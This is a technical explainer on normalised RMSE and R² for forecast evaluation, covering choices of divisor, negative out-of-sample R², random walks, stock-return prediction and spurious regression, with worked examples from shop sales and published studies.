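Another remedy is to divide by a range that leaves out the extremes. *Boiling flow parameter estimation from boundary layer data* (2026) uses the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles because the full range is sensitive to outliers. For normal data, this distance settles at about 3.3 standard deviations, however long the test. The wedding party would barely change this distance, so the score would more than triple along with the RMSE.

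No version of the range works when all the actual values are equal, because the divisor is then zero. This happened in a European Space Agency competition to reconstruct triggers, patterns hidden in forecasting models, where one trigger had the value −0.05 throughout. The organisers used a normalised MAE. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), they added an extra zero to each trigger before calculating its range, which gave this one a range of 0.05. For a trigger made entirely of zeros, they set the range to one billionth and capped each error at 1, so any visible error on that trigger gets the worst possible score.

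### Dividing by the mean

The mean uses every observation and doesn't grow systematically with the length of the test. But it requires a true zero, as MAPE does, and the NRMSE becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. If winter temperatures average 0.5°C and the RMSE is 2°C, the NRMSE is 4.0. The range and the standard deviation avoid both problems because moving the zero point doesn't affect them.

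A negative mean is more dangerous because it reverses the ranking of forecasts. With an average of −0.5°C, an RMSE of 2°C gives an NRMSE of −4 and an RMSE of 4°C gives −8, so a program that picks the lowest score picks the worse forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues define NRMSE with the mean of the absolute actual values, which keeps the score positive but still requires a scale with a meaningful zero.

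For positive data, this version also equals MAPE when it is averaged over many series with one test observation each. With a single observation, the RMSE is |y − f| and the mean is y, so each score is an absolute percentage error. The average therefore favors low forecasts, as MAPE does. This effect fades as each test gets longer, because the mean of the actual values then varies less from one possible outcome to another.

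### Dividing by the standard deviation

The square of this version is the MSE divided by the variance of the actual values. R² is one minus the same ratio, so

NRMSE = √(1 − R²).

When the RMSE is divided by the standard deviation of the actual values, NRMSE and R² both compare a forecast with one that always predicts their mean. Forecast A is that baseline, with an NRMSE of 1 and an R² of 0. Forecast C has an NRMSE of 0.73 and an R² of 0.46. The two measures always rank forecasts the same way on a given test set, so reporting both adds no information, though they give different impressions of the errors. An R² of 0.90 sounds nearly perfect, but it corresponds to an NRMSE of 0.32, an error of about a third of a standard deviation. An NRMSE of 0.10 corresponds to an R² of 0.99.

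The identity holds only if the variance comes from the same test data and divides the sum of squares by n. *xRFM* (2025), which presents a machine-learning method for tabular data, computes it this way, but *Lost in Serialization* divides by n − 1. That would raise the shop's standard deviation to 4.47 and lower A's score to 0.91, which wrongly implies that A beats the mean forecast, even though A is the mean forecast. With 1,000 observations the difference is negligible.

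### Capacity in wind and solar forecasting

A plant's capacity is a practical divisor because, unlike the others, it doesn't vary with the weather during the test. But dividing by capacity makes errors look small. If a solar plant's output averages a fifth of its capacity, an RMSE of 5% of capacity is 25% of average output.

Hoff, Perez and colleagues (2012), in *Reporting of Irradiance Model Relative Errors*, measured how much such choices change the reported error. They compared one year of hourly satellite estimates of sunlight at Hanford, California, with ground measurements. They divided the RMSE and the MAE by average sunlight, by an average weighted towards bright hours, and by a nominal maximum of 1,000 watts per square metre, each with and without night hours. For the same estimates, the reported error ranged from 1.5% (MAE divided by the maximum) to 17.0% (RMSE divided by average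 sunlight), both with night hours included.

Including night hours when scoring a solar forecast can raise or lower the NRMSE, depending on the divisor. If night hours make up half of the year and add no error, including them reduces the RMSE by 29% and halves average sunlight. The RMSE divided by the average therefore rises by 41%, while the RMSE divided by the maximum falls by 29%. Night hours don't change the MAE divided by the average, which Hoff and colleagues preferred after grading the options subjectively. They rated the RMSE divided by capacity second.

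The Solar Forecast Arbiter, a tool for evaluating solar forecasts, fixes the divisor in advance. According to its *Metrics* page, it divides errors in forecasts of a plant's power output by the plant's capacity. It returns no normalised score for sunlight or for weather variables such as wind speed, which is safer than picking an arbitrary divisor.

Missing information makes published results hard to combine. *Evaluation Metrics for Wind Power Forecasts* (2022) reviewed more than a hundred papers and used capacity as the common divisor, but only 66 gave usable normalised errors or the figures needed to calculate them. Many of the others omitted the wind farm's rated power. Even with the same divisor, the highest NRMSE was more than 17 times the lowest, partly because some forecasts were for 10 minutes ahead and others for 72 hours.

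*What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* (2021) examined 180 papers on solar power and found at least 18 kinds of error metric. It distinguished three versions of NRMSE: RMSE divided by average output, RMSE divided by installed or peak capacity, and RMSE calculated on already rescaled data. The third version depends on the range chosen for the rescaling, since the RMSE is twice as large when the same data are rescaled to run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. The review excluded papers that didn't explain their normalisation, along with some others, and kept 66.

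The review's main regressions pooled 1,136 errors from nine different metrics, with no variable for which metric each paper used. In the review, the average error fell from 35% in 2007 to less than 8% in 2020. Forecasts probably did improve, but if later papers divided by capacity more often than earlier ones, some of that fall comes from the change in divisor.

### Training data, test period or whole series

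The mean, range and standard deviation can come from the fitting data, the test period or both together. This choice hardly affects the mean and standard deviation of a series that fluctuates around a steady level, but for a trending series it can matter more than whether the error is divided by the mean or the range.

Suppose weekly sales rise by one case each week, from 1 to 100. The first 80 weeks are for fitting and the last 20 are for testing, and the forecasts for the test period have an RMSE of 3 cases.

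| Source of the divisor | By mean | By range | By standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (weeks 1–80) | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Test period (weeks 81–100) | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Whole series | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Computing the divisor from the test period instead of the training data halves the score normalized by the mean, because sales are higher at the end. It quadruples the other two scores, because sales vary much less over 20 weeks of growth than over 80. The largest of the nine scores for this one set of forecasts is 17 times the smallest.

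R-bloggers recommends dividing by the training mean only for series whose level doesn't change substantially, because new data can change the score dramatically when a series has a trend. Hewamalage and colleagues show that a sudden shift in level causes the same problem. Two series with identical test values and forecasts can receive different scores because one had a different level years earlier. They suggest a moving-window mean as a better divisor for trending data, but it requires choosing a window length.

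One advantage of computing the divisor from training data is that it is known before the forecast is made. Outcomes in the test period can't change it, so forecasters have no incentive to forecast low in case the divisor turns out to be small.

### Comparisons between series

The 2022 survey of loss functions lists easier comparison between data sets as the advantage of NRMSE. This comparison requires removing the units, but that isn't enough, because the divisor determines the weight of each series in an average over several series. In the following example, both series have a mean of 100, but the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has one of 50.

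| Method | RMSE, steady series | RMSE, variable series | Average NRMSE by mean | Average NRMSE by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 30 | 0.175 | **0.55** |
| Y | 8 | 25 | **0.165** | 0.65 |

Y ranks above X when the error is divided by the mean, but below X when it is divided by the standard deviation. Both rankings are valid. Dividing by the mean gives an error of one case the same weight in both series, while dividing by the standard deviation gives it five times as much weight in the steady series as in the other.

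Hewamalage and colleagues point out that dividing every error in the data set by the same constant doesn't change the errors' relative sizes, so series with large values still dominate.

A geometric mean removes the dependence on the divisor. It multiplies the scores together and takes the root, so each series' divisor scales both methods' results by the same factor. X beats Y by 12.2 to 14.1 before any division, and the ratio is the same afterwards. But a nearly perfect score on one series can outweigh bad scores on all the others. *xRFM* adds 0.01 to each score first to limit this effect, which brings back a slight dependence on the divisor.

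### Ranking methods on one fixed test set

NRMSE is safe for ranking methods on a single test set if they all share the same divisor. The ranking and the relative differences are then the same as for RMSE. For example, forecast C's error is 27% lower than A's in every row of the first table. If the divisor is fixed in advance, the best forecast is the mean of the predictive distribution, as it is for RMSE.

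For any wider comparison, readers need enough information to change the divisor themselves. *Temporal Data and Short-Time Averages Improve Multiphase Mass Flow Metering* (2026) reports both the range version (rNRMSE) and the mean version (avgNRMSE). Readers can calculate either one if a paper gives the RMSE in its original units and the number, mean, standard deviation and range of the test observations.

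## R² as a comparison with forecasting the mean

R², or the coefficient of determination, compares a forecast with the mean of the actual values, as the standard deviation version of NRMSE does. It uses squared errors and reverses the scale, so that higher scores are better:

R² = 1 − Σ (y − f)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean of the actual values. The top of the fraction is the forecast's total squared error, and the bottom is the total squared error of always forecasting ȳ. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast that does as well as the mean scores 0, and one that does worse than the mean scores below 0.

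For the shop's six weeks, Forecast A is the mean forecast, so its total squared error of 100 is the denominator.

| Forecast | Total squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| A: always 9 | 100 | 0 |
| B: always 1 | 484 | −3.84 |
| C: actual plus 3 | 54 | 0.46 |

Compared with forecasting the mean, C has 46% less squared error and B has 4.84 times as much. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines R² on new data as this kind of comparison, between a model and one that uses only the average. A positive R² is the share of the mean forecast's squared error that the model removes.

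### Scores on the data used for fitting

Least squares regression fits the line with the lowest total squared error. If the line has an intercept (a fitted constant term), a flat line at ȳ is one of the options. The fitted line can't have a larger total squared error than the flat one, so its R² can't be below 0. R² can't be above 1 either, because squared errors are never negative.

For the same reason, adding a predictor never lowers R² on the fitting data, even if the predictor is random noise, because least squares could always give it a coefficient of zero. With enough coefficients, the fit becomes perfect. A fifth-degree polynomial has six coefficients and passes exactly through the shop's six weekly sales figures, for an R² of 1. Its forecast for week 7 is 261 cases, although the shop has never sold more than 14 in a week.

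### Negative scores on new data

R² can be negative on a test period because the model's coefficients came from other data. Hawinkel and colleagues give its range on new data as minus infinity to 1.

Plausible forecasts can have a negative R². *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 21 actual values between 40 and 60, with a mean of 50. Always forecasting 50 gives an R² of 0. A forecaster who always forecasts 45, the mean of their earlier data, gets −0.68. Forecasts that are always 15 too high get −5.14, even though they follow every rise and fall perfectly.

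For any constant forecast c, R² equals −(c − ȳ)² divided by the variance of the actual values, so no constant can score above 0. The only constant that scores 0 is ȳ, the mean of the test period, which nobody knows in advance. A negative R² therefore doesn't prove that a simple average would have been better at the time. In the example, a model with an R² of −0.3 has a larger squared error than a forecast of 50 but a smaller one than a forecast of 45, which was the average available.

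The same thing happens in leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others. *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation* (2016) points out that predicting the average of the remaining data gives a negative R² when ȳ is the average of the whole data set. With n observations, the score is 1 − (n/(n − 1))², which is −0.44 for the shop's six weeks and −0.02 for 100 weeks. Using the average of the remaining data in the denominator as well makes the score exactly 0.

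A regression on relevant predictors can also predict worse than the mean, because it has more coefficients to estimate and each estimate adds error. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derives approximate formulas for the expected R² of least squares under leave-one-out cross-validation. With ten predictors and 100 observations, none much more influential than the rest, the predictors must explain about 12% of the variance in the population before the fitted model is expected to match the mean. With skewed and correlated predictors, the threshold can rise to about 19%. Ten useless predictors would have an expected R² of about −0.13 on held-out data but about 0.10 on the data used to fit the model.

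Tipton applied the formulas to a published study that predicted the personality of 624 people from their smartphone use. The results indicated that least squares could not be expected to predict better than the mean, but that ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, could.

### Kvålseth's nine formulas

Tarald Kvålseth's *Cautionary Note about R²* (1985) lists eight formulas that people used for R² and adds a ninth of his own. *Package 'kvr2'* (Kobayashi, 2026) documents software that calculates all nine. The six that measure variation around the mean give the same value on the data used to fit a least squares line with an intercept. They can differ when the line is forced through zero or when the analyst fits the model to logarithms.

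kvr2's *The Pitfalls of R-squared* works through two data sets with a line forced through zero. The first is Kvålseth's own, in which y rises from 15 to 92 as x goes from 1 to 6. In the second, y falls from 180 to 145 as x goes from 110 to 200. The table gives four of the nine results.

| Formula | Rising data | Falling data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − Σ(y − f)² / Σ(y − ȳ)² | 0.978 | −8.22 |
| Σ(f − ȳ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)² | 1.084 | 4.39 |
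| 1 − Σ(y − f)² / Σy² | 0.996 | 0.93 |
| 1 − (median of \|y − f\| / median of \|y − ȳ\|)² | 0.972 | −9.02 |

On the falling data, the fitted line slopes upwards because it has to start from zero. The usual formula, in the first row, shows that the line is far worse than the mean. The formula in the second row compares the variation of the forecasts with that of the actual values, and it can exceed 1 when the line has no intercept. Readers can at least tell from a result of 4.39 that something is wrong. The 0.93 in the third row is more misleading because it looks like a good score. The formula in that row compares the line with a forecast of zero, which almost any forecast beats when the actual values are around 160.

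The statistical programming language R switches between these formulas automatically. According to its documentation, quoted in the mailing-list thread *R-squared value for linear regression passing through origin using lm()*, R measures deviations from the mean if the model has an intercept and from zero otherwise. For Kvålseth's data, removing the intercept raises the reported R² from 0.981 to 0.996, although the RMSE also rises, from 3.62 to 3.90.

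According to Microsoft's *Changes to internal calculations of linear trendlines in a chart*, Excel versions before May 2020 used the usual R² formula for a straight trendline through zero, and later versions use Σf² / Σy². For a least squares line through zero, this equals the formula in the third row. For the same line on the same chart, an older version can therefore show 0.978 and a newer one 0.996, or −8.22 and 0.93 for the falling data. Since April 2021, Excel has also calculated R² for exponential and power curves from the original values instead of their logarithms.

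Kvålseth generally preferred the usual formula because it never exceeds 1 and has a clear meaning as a reduction in error. The formula also needs only the forecasts and the actual values, so it works for a neural network or a manager's guess as well as for a regression line.

### The spread of the actual values

Suppose a forecast has no bias and its errors have a variance of 1. If the actual values have a variance of 2, R² is 0.5. If they have a variance of 100, R² is 0.99. A weather forecaster who typically misses by one degree could get an R² of 0.5 in a tropical city, where the temperature hardly changes, and 0.99 in a city with hot summers and freezing winters.

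The shop's Forecast C, which is 3 cases too high every week, shows how much a single week can matter. The last row adds a promotion week in which the shop sells 109 cases and C forecasts 112.

| Weeks scored | RMSE of C | R² of C |
|---|---|---|
| Five weeks, without the slow week | 3 | −0.94 |
| All six weeks | 3 | 0.46 |
| Six weeks and the promotion week | 3 | 0.99 |

C's error is the same every week, and only the spread of sales changes. So a company that compares forecast R² across products is partly comparing how much their sales vary. Removing outliers before scoring can also turn a good R² negative, even though the forecasts haven't changed.

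If the actual values don't vary at all, the denominator of R² is zero. Baygin and colleagues explain that R² is then 0/0 for a perfect forecast and minus infinity for any other. This happens, for example, when nobody buys a particular spare part during the test period. If the actual values vary only slightly, R² is defined, but a trivial error can make it an enormous negative number.

### What a high R² leaves open

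R² does not show how large the errors are unless the spread of the data is also known. If daily electricity demand has a standard deviation of 50,000 megawatt-hours, an R² of 0.99 means an RMSE of 5,000 megawatt-hours, which a grid operator needs to compare with its reserves.

A high R² doesn't show that the model is correct. If y is the square of x, a straight line fitted to x = 1 to 10 has an R² of 0.95, but at x = 20 the line gives 198 and the true value is 400.

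A good forecast can also have a low R². The statistician in Gneiting's simulation forecast the exact mean of a volatile asset every day, yet her R², calculated from his published squared errors, was only about 0.24. No one with the same information could expect to do better, because most of the variation was unpredictable.

Some statisticians dislike R². University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* begins with a 2015 Reddit post in which a student said that a professor, Cosma Shalizi of Carnegie Mellon University, had ranted about R² values being "essentially useless". The examples of the straight line and the volatile asset support this view if R² is meant to test whether a model is correct. But R² is still useful for forecasts on a test period, because it shows whether they had a smaller squared error than the mean.

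### The argument for R² as the standard measure

Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, recommend R² as the standard way to evaluate regression in every scientific field. They argue mainly that MAE, MSE, RMSE and MAPE have no upper limit, so a value of 0.7 could be excellent or terrible. An R² of 0.8, they argue, clearly indicates a very good model whatever the units. R² would therefore let a reader compare a study that predicts depression on a 0–100 scale with one that uses a 0–10 scale.

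SMAPE also has fixed limits, so most of the paper's examples compare it with R². In one example, the actual values are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and every forecast is correct except for ten that are zero. The MAE and RMSE below are calculated from the same numbers.

| Where the ten zeros fall | SMAPE | MAE | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values 1–10 | 20% | 0.55 | 1.96 | 0.995 |
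| Actual values 51–60 | 20% | 5.55 | 17.6 | 0.629 |
| Actual values 91–100 | 20% | 9.55 | 30.2 | −0.096 |

This is a valid criticism of SMAPE, which gives a zero forecast an error of 200% whether the actual value is 1 or 100. But it isn't a reason to prefer R² to MAE or RMSE, which also give different values for the three cases.

In another example, the actual values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the forecast is always 1. SMAPE is only 24%, while R² is −0.35, and Chicco and colleagues conclude that R² correctly identifies a very poor model. But the forecast is exactly right five times out of seven, and because it is the median, its MAE is 0.43, compared with 0.61 for always forecasting the mean. R² is negative because it is based on squared error, and the mean is the constant forecast with the lowest squared error. Whether the forecast is poor therefore depends on its use.

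R² shows a model's failure more clearly than SMAPE in their third comparison. Twenty points lie close to a straight line, and a polynomial passes exactly through the first ten and then veers off. Over all twenty points, the polynomial's R² is about −46 billion, which is plainly a bad score. Its SMAPE is 100%, half the maximum, because it averages ten perfect forecasts with ten that have the maximum error of 200%.

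The same example also shows how unstable R² can be. Chicco and colleagues scored the correct model, the straight line, on the first two points, then the first three, and so on. Its R² was −16.2 on two points, −0.18 on three and 0.96 on all twenty. The noise was small throughout, but the first two actual values were so close together that even a small error was large compared with the difference between them.

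They also claim that R² is high only if a model gets most of the values in each group right. In their example, a forecast of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 2 for actual values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 has an R² of 0 and a SMAPE of 22%. A forecast for the shop is a counterexample. It predicts 9 cases in each of the six ordinary weeks and 109 in the promotion week, and it has an R² of 0.99 although it captures none of the differences between ordinary weeks.

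### Why R² and MSE give the same ranking

On a fixed test set, R² ranks forecasts exactly as MSE and RMSE do, because its denominator is the same for every forecast. Chicco and colleagues say so, but they later count this agreement as evidence for R².

One study compared three methods for predicting the stage of liver disease from the health records of 615 people. Its results are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

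| Method | R² | MSE | RMSE | MAE | MAPE | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | **0.756** | **0.133** | **0.361** | **0.149** | 9.2% | 180.8% |
| Linear regression | 0.535 | 0.260 | 0.498 | 0.283 | 19.7% | 184.0% |
| Decision tree | 0.423 | 0.311 | 0.546 | 0.157 | **8.0%** | **7.3%** |

R², MSE and RMSE rank the methods in the order shown. MAE ranks the decision tree second, and MAPE and SMAPE rank it first. Chicco and colleagues argue that the agreement of three of the six measures suggests that R² is the most informative. But those three are one measure in three forms, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than MAE's different ranking. Even a majority wouldn't show which measure is the most informative, because different forecasts minimize MSE and MAE.

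The SMAPE scores above 180% probably come from the healthy people, who made up 88% of the sample. If the data recorded them as zero, any forecast even slightly above zero would get the maximum error of 200%. A decision tree can predict exactly zero for a whole group of people, which would explain its score of 7.3%. This is another reason to distrust SMAPE, but it doesn't help in choosing between R² and the other measures.

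On a second data set of 2,111 obesity records, every measure except SMAPE ranked the three methods in the same order. Chicco and colleagues count this as five measures against one, but R², MSE and RMSE always give the same ranking on a given data set, so counting them once makes it three against one.

The main advantage of R² is that it compares a model's error with an easily understood reference, the error from forecasting the mean. The random forest's RMSE of 0.361 is hard to interpret on its own, whereas its R² of 0.756 means that its squared error was roughly three quarters lower than that of the mean. Negative values can be interpreted the same way. An R² of −0.5 means that the squared error was one and a half times that of the mean, although Chicco and colleagues say that this value alone gives little indication of how bad a model is.

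Other measures can use a similar reference point. For example, 1 minus the ratio of a forecast's MAE to the MAE of always forecasting the median is 0 for the median and 1 for a perfect forecast. R²'s comparison with the mean is less useful when the mean is easy to beat, and almost any forecast beats it on a series with a strong trend.

### Averaging R² over several series

R² and RMSE can rank methods differently when people average scores over test sets with different spreads. Wu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *CAME*, compared methods for forecasting the next quarter's revenue of 12 large technology companies, with 28 quarters for each. They calculated each measure for every company and then averaged across companies. Here are four of the methods, with RMSE in billions of each company's reporting currency.

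| Method | Average RMSE | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given only company filings | 22.49 | −15.0 |
| Language model given only management's discussion of results | 14.07 | −63.9 |
| Language model given a wide range of text | 4.13 | 0.876 |
| TimeGPT-1, a pretrained forecasting model | 3.75 | 0.842 |

In the first two rows, the method with the lower RMSE has the much lower R². RMSE and R² also rank the methods in the last two rows differently. Companies with large revenues have the most influence on the average RMSE, while a company with steady revenue can dominate the average R², because R² divides its squared errors by a small variance. The average R² of −63.9 has a standard deviation of 180 across the 12 companies, so one or two of them probably account for most of it.

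A very short test set can have the same effect. Wu and colleagues also scored their method separately on the quarters for which management had given only vague or indirect guidance about revenue. It had lower errors than their statistical baseline on all four error measures but a worse average R² (−3.44 against −3.29). They attribute the worse R² mainly to Intel, which had only two quarters in this group. With two observations, the denominator of R² is half the squared difference between them, so R² can be hugely negative when the two values are similar.

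When the test sets all come from the same data, as in cross-validation, the solution is to add up the squared errors from all of them and divide once. Hawinkel and colleagues calculate their main estimate of R² this way. Pooling doesn't work as well for companies of very different sizes, because the largest would dominate the total, and most of the spread around a common mean would come from the differences in size. Listing each company's R² separately, with the number of quarters behind it, avoids both problems.

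## R² on trending and slowly drifting series

The mean of the test period is a weak reference for a series that trends. In the earlier example, weekly sales rise by one case a week from 1 to 100, and the last 20 weeks are the test period. Their mean is 90.5, which is 9.5 cases too high in the first week and 9.5 too low in the last, and its MSE is 33.25. The naive forecast repeats the previous week's sales and is always one case too low, so its MSE is 1. Its R² is therefore 0.97, even though it never predicts the rise.

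At the end of week 80, a forecaster using the historical average would have predicted 40.5, far below sales in any test week.

### The naive forecast on a random walk

This can also happen without a steady trend. Suppose the unpredictable steps of a random walk have a variance of 1. The error of the naive forecast is the step itself, so its expected squared error is 1.

The values vary much more than this around their own mean. Two values k steps apart differ by the sum of k independent steps, so their expected squared difference is k. For the same reason, the variance of a random walk grows in proportion to time, as Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, point out. The variance of any set of numbers is half the average squared difference between two of them picked at random. Two random dates in a series of n steps are about n/3 steps apart on average, so the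 expected variance is about n/6, and

R² ≈ 1 − 1/(n/6) = 1 − 6/n.

| Length of the test | Expected variance of the actual values | R² of the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 8.3 | 0.88 |
| 250 | 41.7 | 0.976 |
| 1,000 | 166.7 | 0.994 |

A year has about 250 trading days, so daily forecasts that always predict no change have an R² of about 0.976 over one year and 0.994 over four.

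The formula divides one expected value by another, so the R² of a single random walk can differ from the formula's value. A walk that stays near its starting point has a small variance and a lower R². At 250 steps, the median R² is about 0.966, and 90% of walks have an R² between about 0.89 and 0.99.

These scores also assume a rolling origin, where the forecaster sees each new value before forecasting the next. If she forecasts all 250 days from a single date, the naive forecast is a constant, its expected squared error is about three times the variance, and its R² is about −2. If the origin rolls but she forecasts h days ahead, R² is about 1 − 6h/n, which is 0.52 for forecasts 20 days ahead. So readers can't interpret R² on such a series unless they know the forecast horizon and the length of the test.

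A graph can mislead in the same way. The naive forecast looks like the actual series shifted one step to the right. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that viewers notice the small horizontal gap between the two lines, but the error is the vertical gap.

### Scoring the changes

One remedy is to subtract the previous value from both the forecast f and the actual value y, and calculate R² on the predicted and actual changes. Each error stays the same, because (y − previous value) − (f − previous value) = y − f, so MAE and RMSE stay the same too. Only the denominator of R² is different, because it now uses the variance of the changes instead of the variance of the levels.

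For the random walk, this reduces the denominator from about n/6 to about 1. The naive forecast always predicts a change of zero, and for 250 steps its R² falls from 0.976 to about −0.004.

Scoring the changes also makes real skill easier to see. Suppose a model predicts 5% of the variance of the daily changes, which would be remarkable for a share price. Over 250 days, its R² on the levels is 0.977, compared with 0.976 for the naive forecast. Its R² on the changes is 0.05, compared with 0 for the naive forecast.

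### The S&P 500 benchmark

Real share prices give similar results. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) forecasts the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025. It tests five linear regressions and 24 configurations of recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and averages each network configuration's results over 30 training runs.

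They reported the correlation between forecasts and actual values, which was 0.9973 for the naive forecast and between 0.9967 and 0.9972 for every model. They did not report R², but the naive forecast's correlation and RMSE imply that the index had a standard deviation of roughly 720 points during the test. The last two columns below follow from that estimate and the reported RMSEs.

| Method | RMSE (points) | Correlation | R² against the test mean | R² against the naive forecast |
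|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 53.16 | 0.9973 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Best network, three layers | 53.97 | 0.9972 | 0.994 | −0.03 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | 0.9971 | 0.994 | −0.06 |
| Worst network, one layer | 58.79 | 0.9967 | 0.993 | −0.22 |

All the models have an R² above 0.99, and none has a lower average RMSE than the naive forecast. On a pure random walk of 966 steps, the naive forecast would have an R² of about 1 − 6/966, or 0.994, so the models' high scores are about what one would expect if the next day's change were unpredictable.

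Sitaula and Opitz also averaged the forecasts of ten networks for each of two configurations. The combined forecasts had RMSEs of 53.71 and 53.90, and neither differed significantly from the naive forecast's 53.16, so the results don't prove that the networks are worse.

Sitaula and Opitz blame evaluation practices for much better results in earlier studies. Some researchers smooth the prices in the test period, so they score forecasts against a series that nobody could trade, and then publish only the best of many training runs. They estimate that these practices can lower RMSE from about 55 points to about 34. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that smoothing a whole series before splitting it also leaks future values into the fitting data.

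A close fit to the price level doesn't guarantee skill at predicting direction either. In *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, Chen (2026) forecast the daily closing price of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had a MAPE of only 1.3%. It predicted the direction of the price change correctly on 52.8% of days, while always predicting a rise was correct on 52.6%.

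A logistic regression trained directly on the direction did much better, at 71.1%. But the models were given the day's opening price, which Chen's simple baselines did not use. A fairer naive forecast would repeat the opening price. If daily changes follow a bell curve and a third of their variance arises overnight, the overnight move alone gives the right direction about 70% of the time, so the regression may have learned little else.

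### The average known at the forecast date

A stock return is already a change, so comparing return forecasts with a mean is sensible. Financial economists use an out-of-sample R² that replaces the mean of the test period with an average known at the time:

R² = 1 − Σ (r − f)² / Σ (r − r̄)²

Here r is the return in a given month, f is its forecast, and r̄ is the average of all returns up to the month before, recalculated every month. A positive score means the forecasts had a smaller squared error than this average, which investors could have used at the time.

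Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, used this measure to reply to Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch. Goyal and Welch had found that the historical average almost always forecast the American stock market better than regressions on variables such as dividends and interest rates. Campbell and Thompson argued that no sensible investor would follow such a regression blindly. They replaced its forecast with the historical average whenever the estimated coefficient had the wrong sign, and with zero whenever the forecast return was negative. (Returns here are in excess of the risk-free interest rate.)

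The table shows four of their twelve predictors for monthly returns up to 2005. The first column of scores is for regressions fitted to the whole sample.

| Predictor | R² on the fitting data | Out-of-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² with both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends / price | 1.13% | −0.65% | 0.08% |
| Ten-year average earnings / price | 1.36% | 0.33% | 0.43% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.86% | 0.52% | 0.55% |
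| Consumption relative to wealth | 2.60% | −1.36% | 0.27% |

With the restrictions, eight predictors have a positive score instead of five. Consumption relative to wealth fit past data best of all twelve predictors but, without the restrictions, gave the worst monthly forecasts. It had a short history and needed three separate coefficients.

The test slightly favors the restricted regressions, because Campbell and Thompson took the expected sign of each coefficient from the full sample, which investors in the 1930s did not have. This matters less for the valuation ratios, since theory alone suggests that shares priced low relative to dividends or earnings should have higher returns.

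Campbell and Thompson show that an R² of only 0.43% can be worth money. In their model, an investor who adjusts her shareholding to the forecast raises her average excess return by a proportion of roughly R² divided by the square of the Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. The monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108, and its square is 1.2%, so the gain is about 0.43/1.2, or 36%. Some of this gain is compensation for taking more risk, and the calculation leaves out trading costs.

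By the same reasoning, a high R² for stock returns should arouse suspicion, because the forecasts would be too profitable to believe. *Forecasting Stock Market Returns* (Ferreira and Santa-Clara, 2008) forecasts dividends, earnings growth and changes in the price–earnings ratio separately, and reports an out-of-sample R² of nearly 1.6% for monthly returns. Under Campbell and Thompson's rule, that implies a gain of about 130%, which calls for more caution than a gain of 36%.

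If returns are truly unpredictable, a regression's out-of-sample R² should be slightly below zero because of the error in its estimated coefficient. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that returns are predictable, even though an investor would have done just as well with the average. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) uses Clark and West's significance test, which allows for this error, and finds that only the dividend–price ratio forecasts reliably.

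### The naive forecast as the reference

The historical average works as a reference for returns because they have no strong trend. For the rising sales at the start of this section, it is an even weaker reference than the mean of the test period. Replacing the test-period mean of 90.5 with the historical average of 40.5 raises the naive forecast's R² from 0.97 to 0.9996.

For levels that trend or drift, the naive forecast is a better reference:

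R² = 1 − Σ (y − f)² / Σ (y − previous value)²

The naive forecast now scores 0, and a positive score means a method is more accurate than it. MASE makes a similar comparison with absolute errors.

*Statistics of Fit*, in SAS's software documentation, lists Andrew Harvey's version of R² next to the ordinary one. Harvey's version compares the model with a random walk with drift, which forecasts each value by adding the average change to the previous value. This is essentially the same as calculating R² on the changes, since the drift is their mean. On SAS's user forum, rselukar, an employee, recommends Harvey's version over other simple measures of fit for series without a stable level, but confirms that it ignores seasonality.

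Seasonality can make the ordinary naive forecast a worse reference than the mean. Suppose a shop's expected sales are 20, 60, 100 and 60 cases in the four quarters of every year, plus independent noise with a variance of 50. The actual values have a variance of about 850. Repeating the previous quarter has an expected squared error of 1,700, while repeating the same quarter of the previous year has one of 100. A method with a squared error of 110 then has three very different scores:

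| Reference | R² of the method |
|---|---|
| Previous quarter | 0.94 |
| Mean | 0.87 |
| Same quarter of the previous year | −0.10 |

Only the last score, which uses the seasonal naive forecast as its baseline, shows that the shop would do better to reuse last year's figures. The shop could improve on that forecast by averaging several past years, which gets closer to the four expected values than a single year does. Someone who knew those values exactly would have a squared error of 50 and an R² of 0.5 against the seasonal naive forecast.

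### Trends and relationships fitted to past data

R² on the data used for fitting is even less reliable evidence about the future, because two series that drift independently can appear closely related. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of unrelated 50-value random walks and fitted one series in each pair to the other by least squares. By the usual test, the relationship was significant at the 5% level in about three quarters of the pairs.

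They then used up to five unrelated random walks as predictors. The table gives the average corrected R², which adjusts for the number of coefficients.

| Unrelated predictors | Corrected R², levels | Corrected R², changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.46 | −0.007 |
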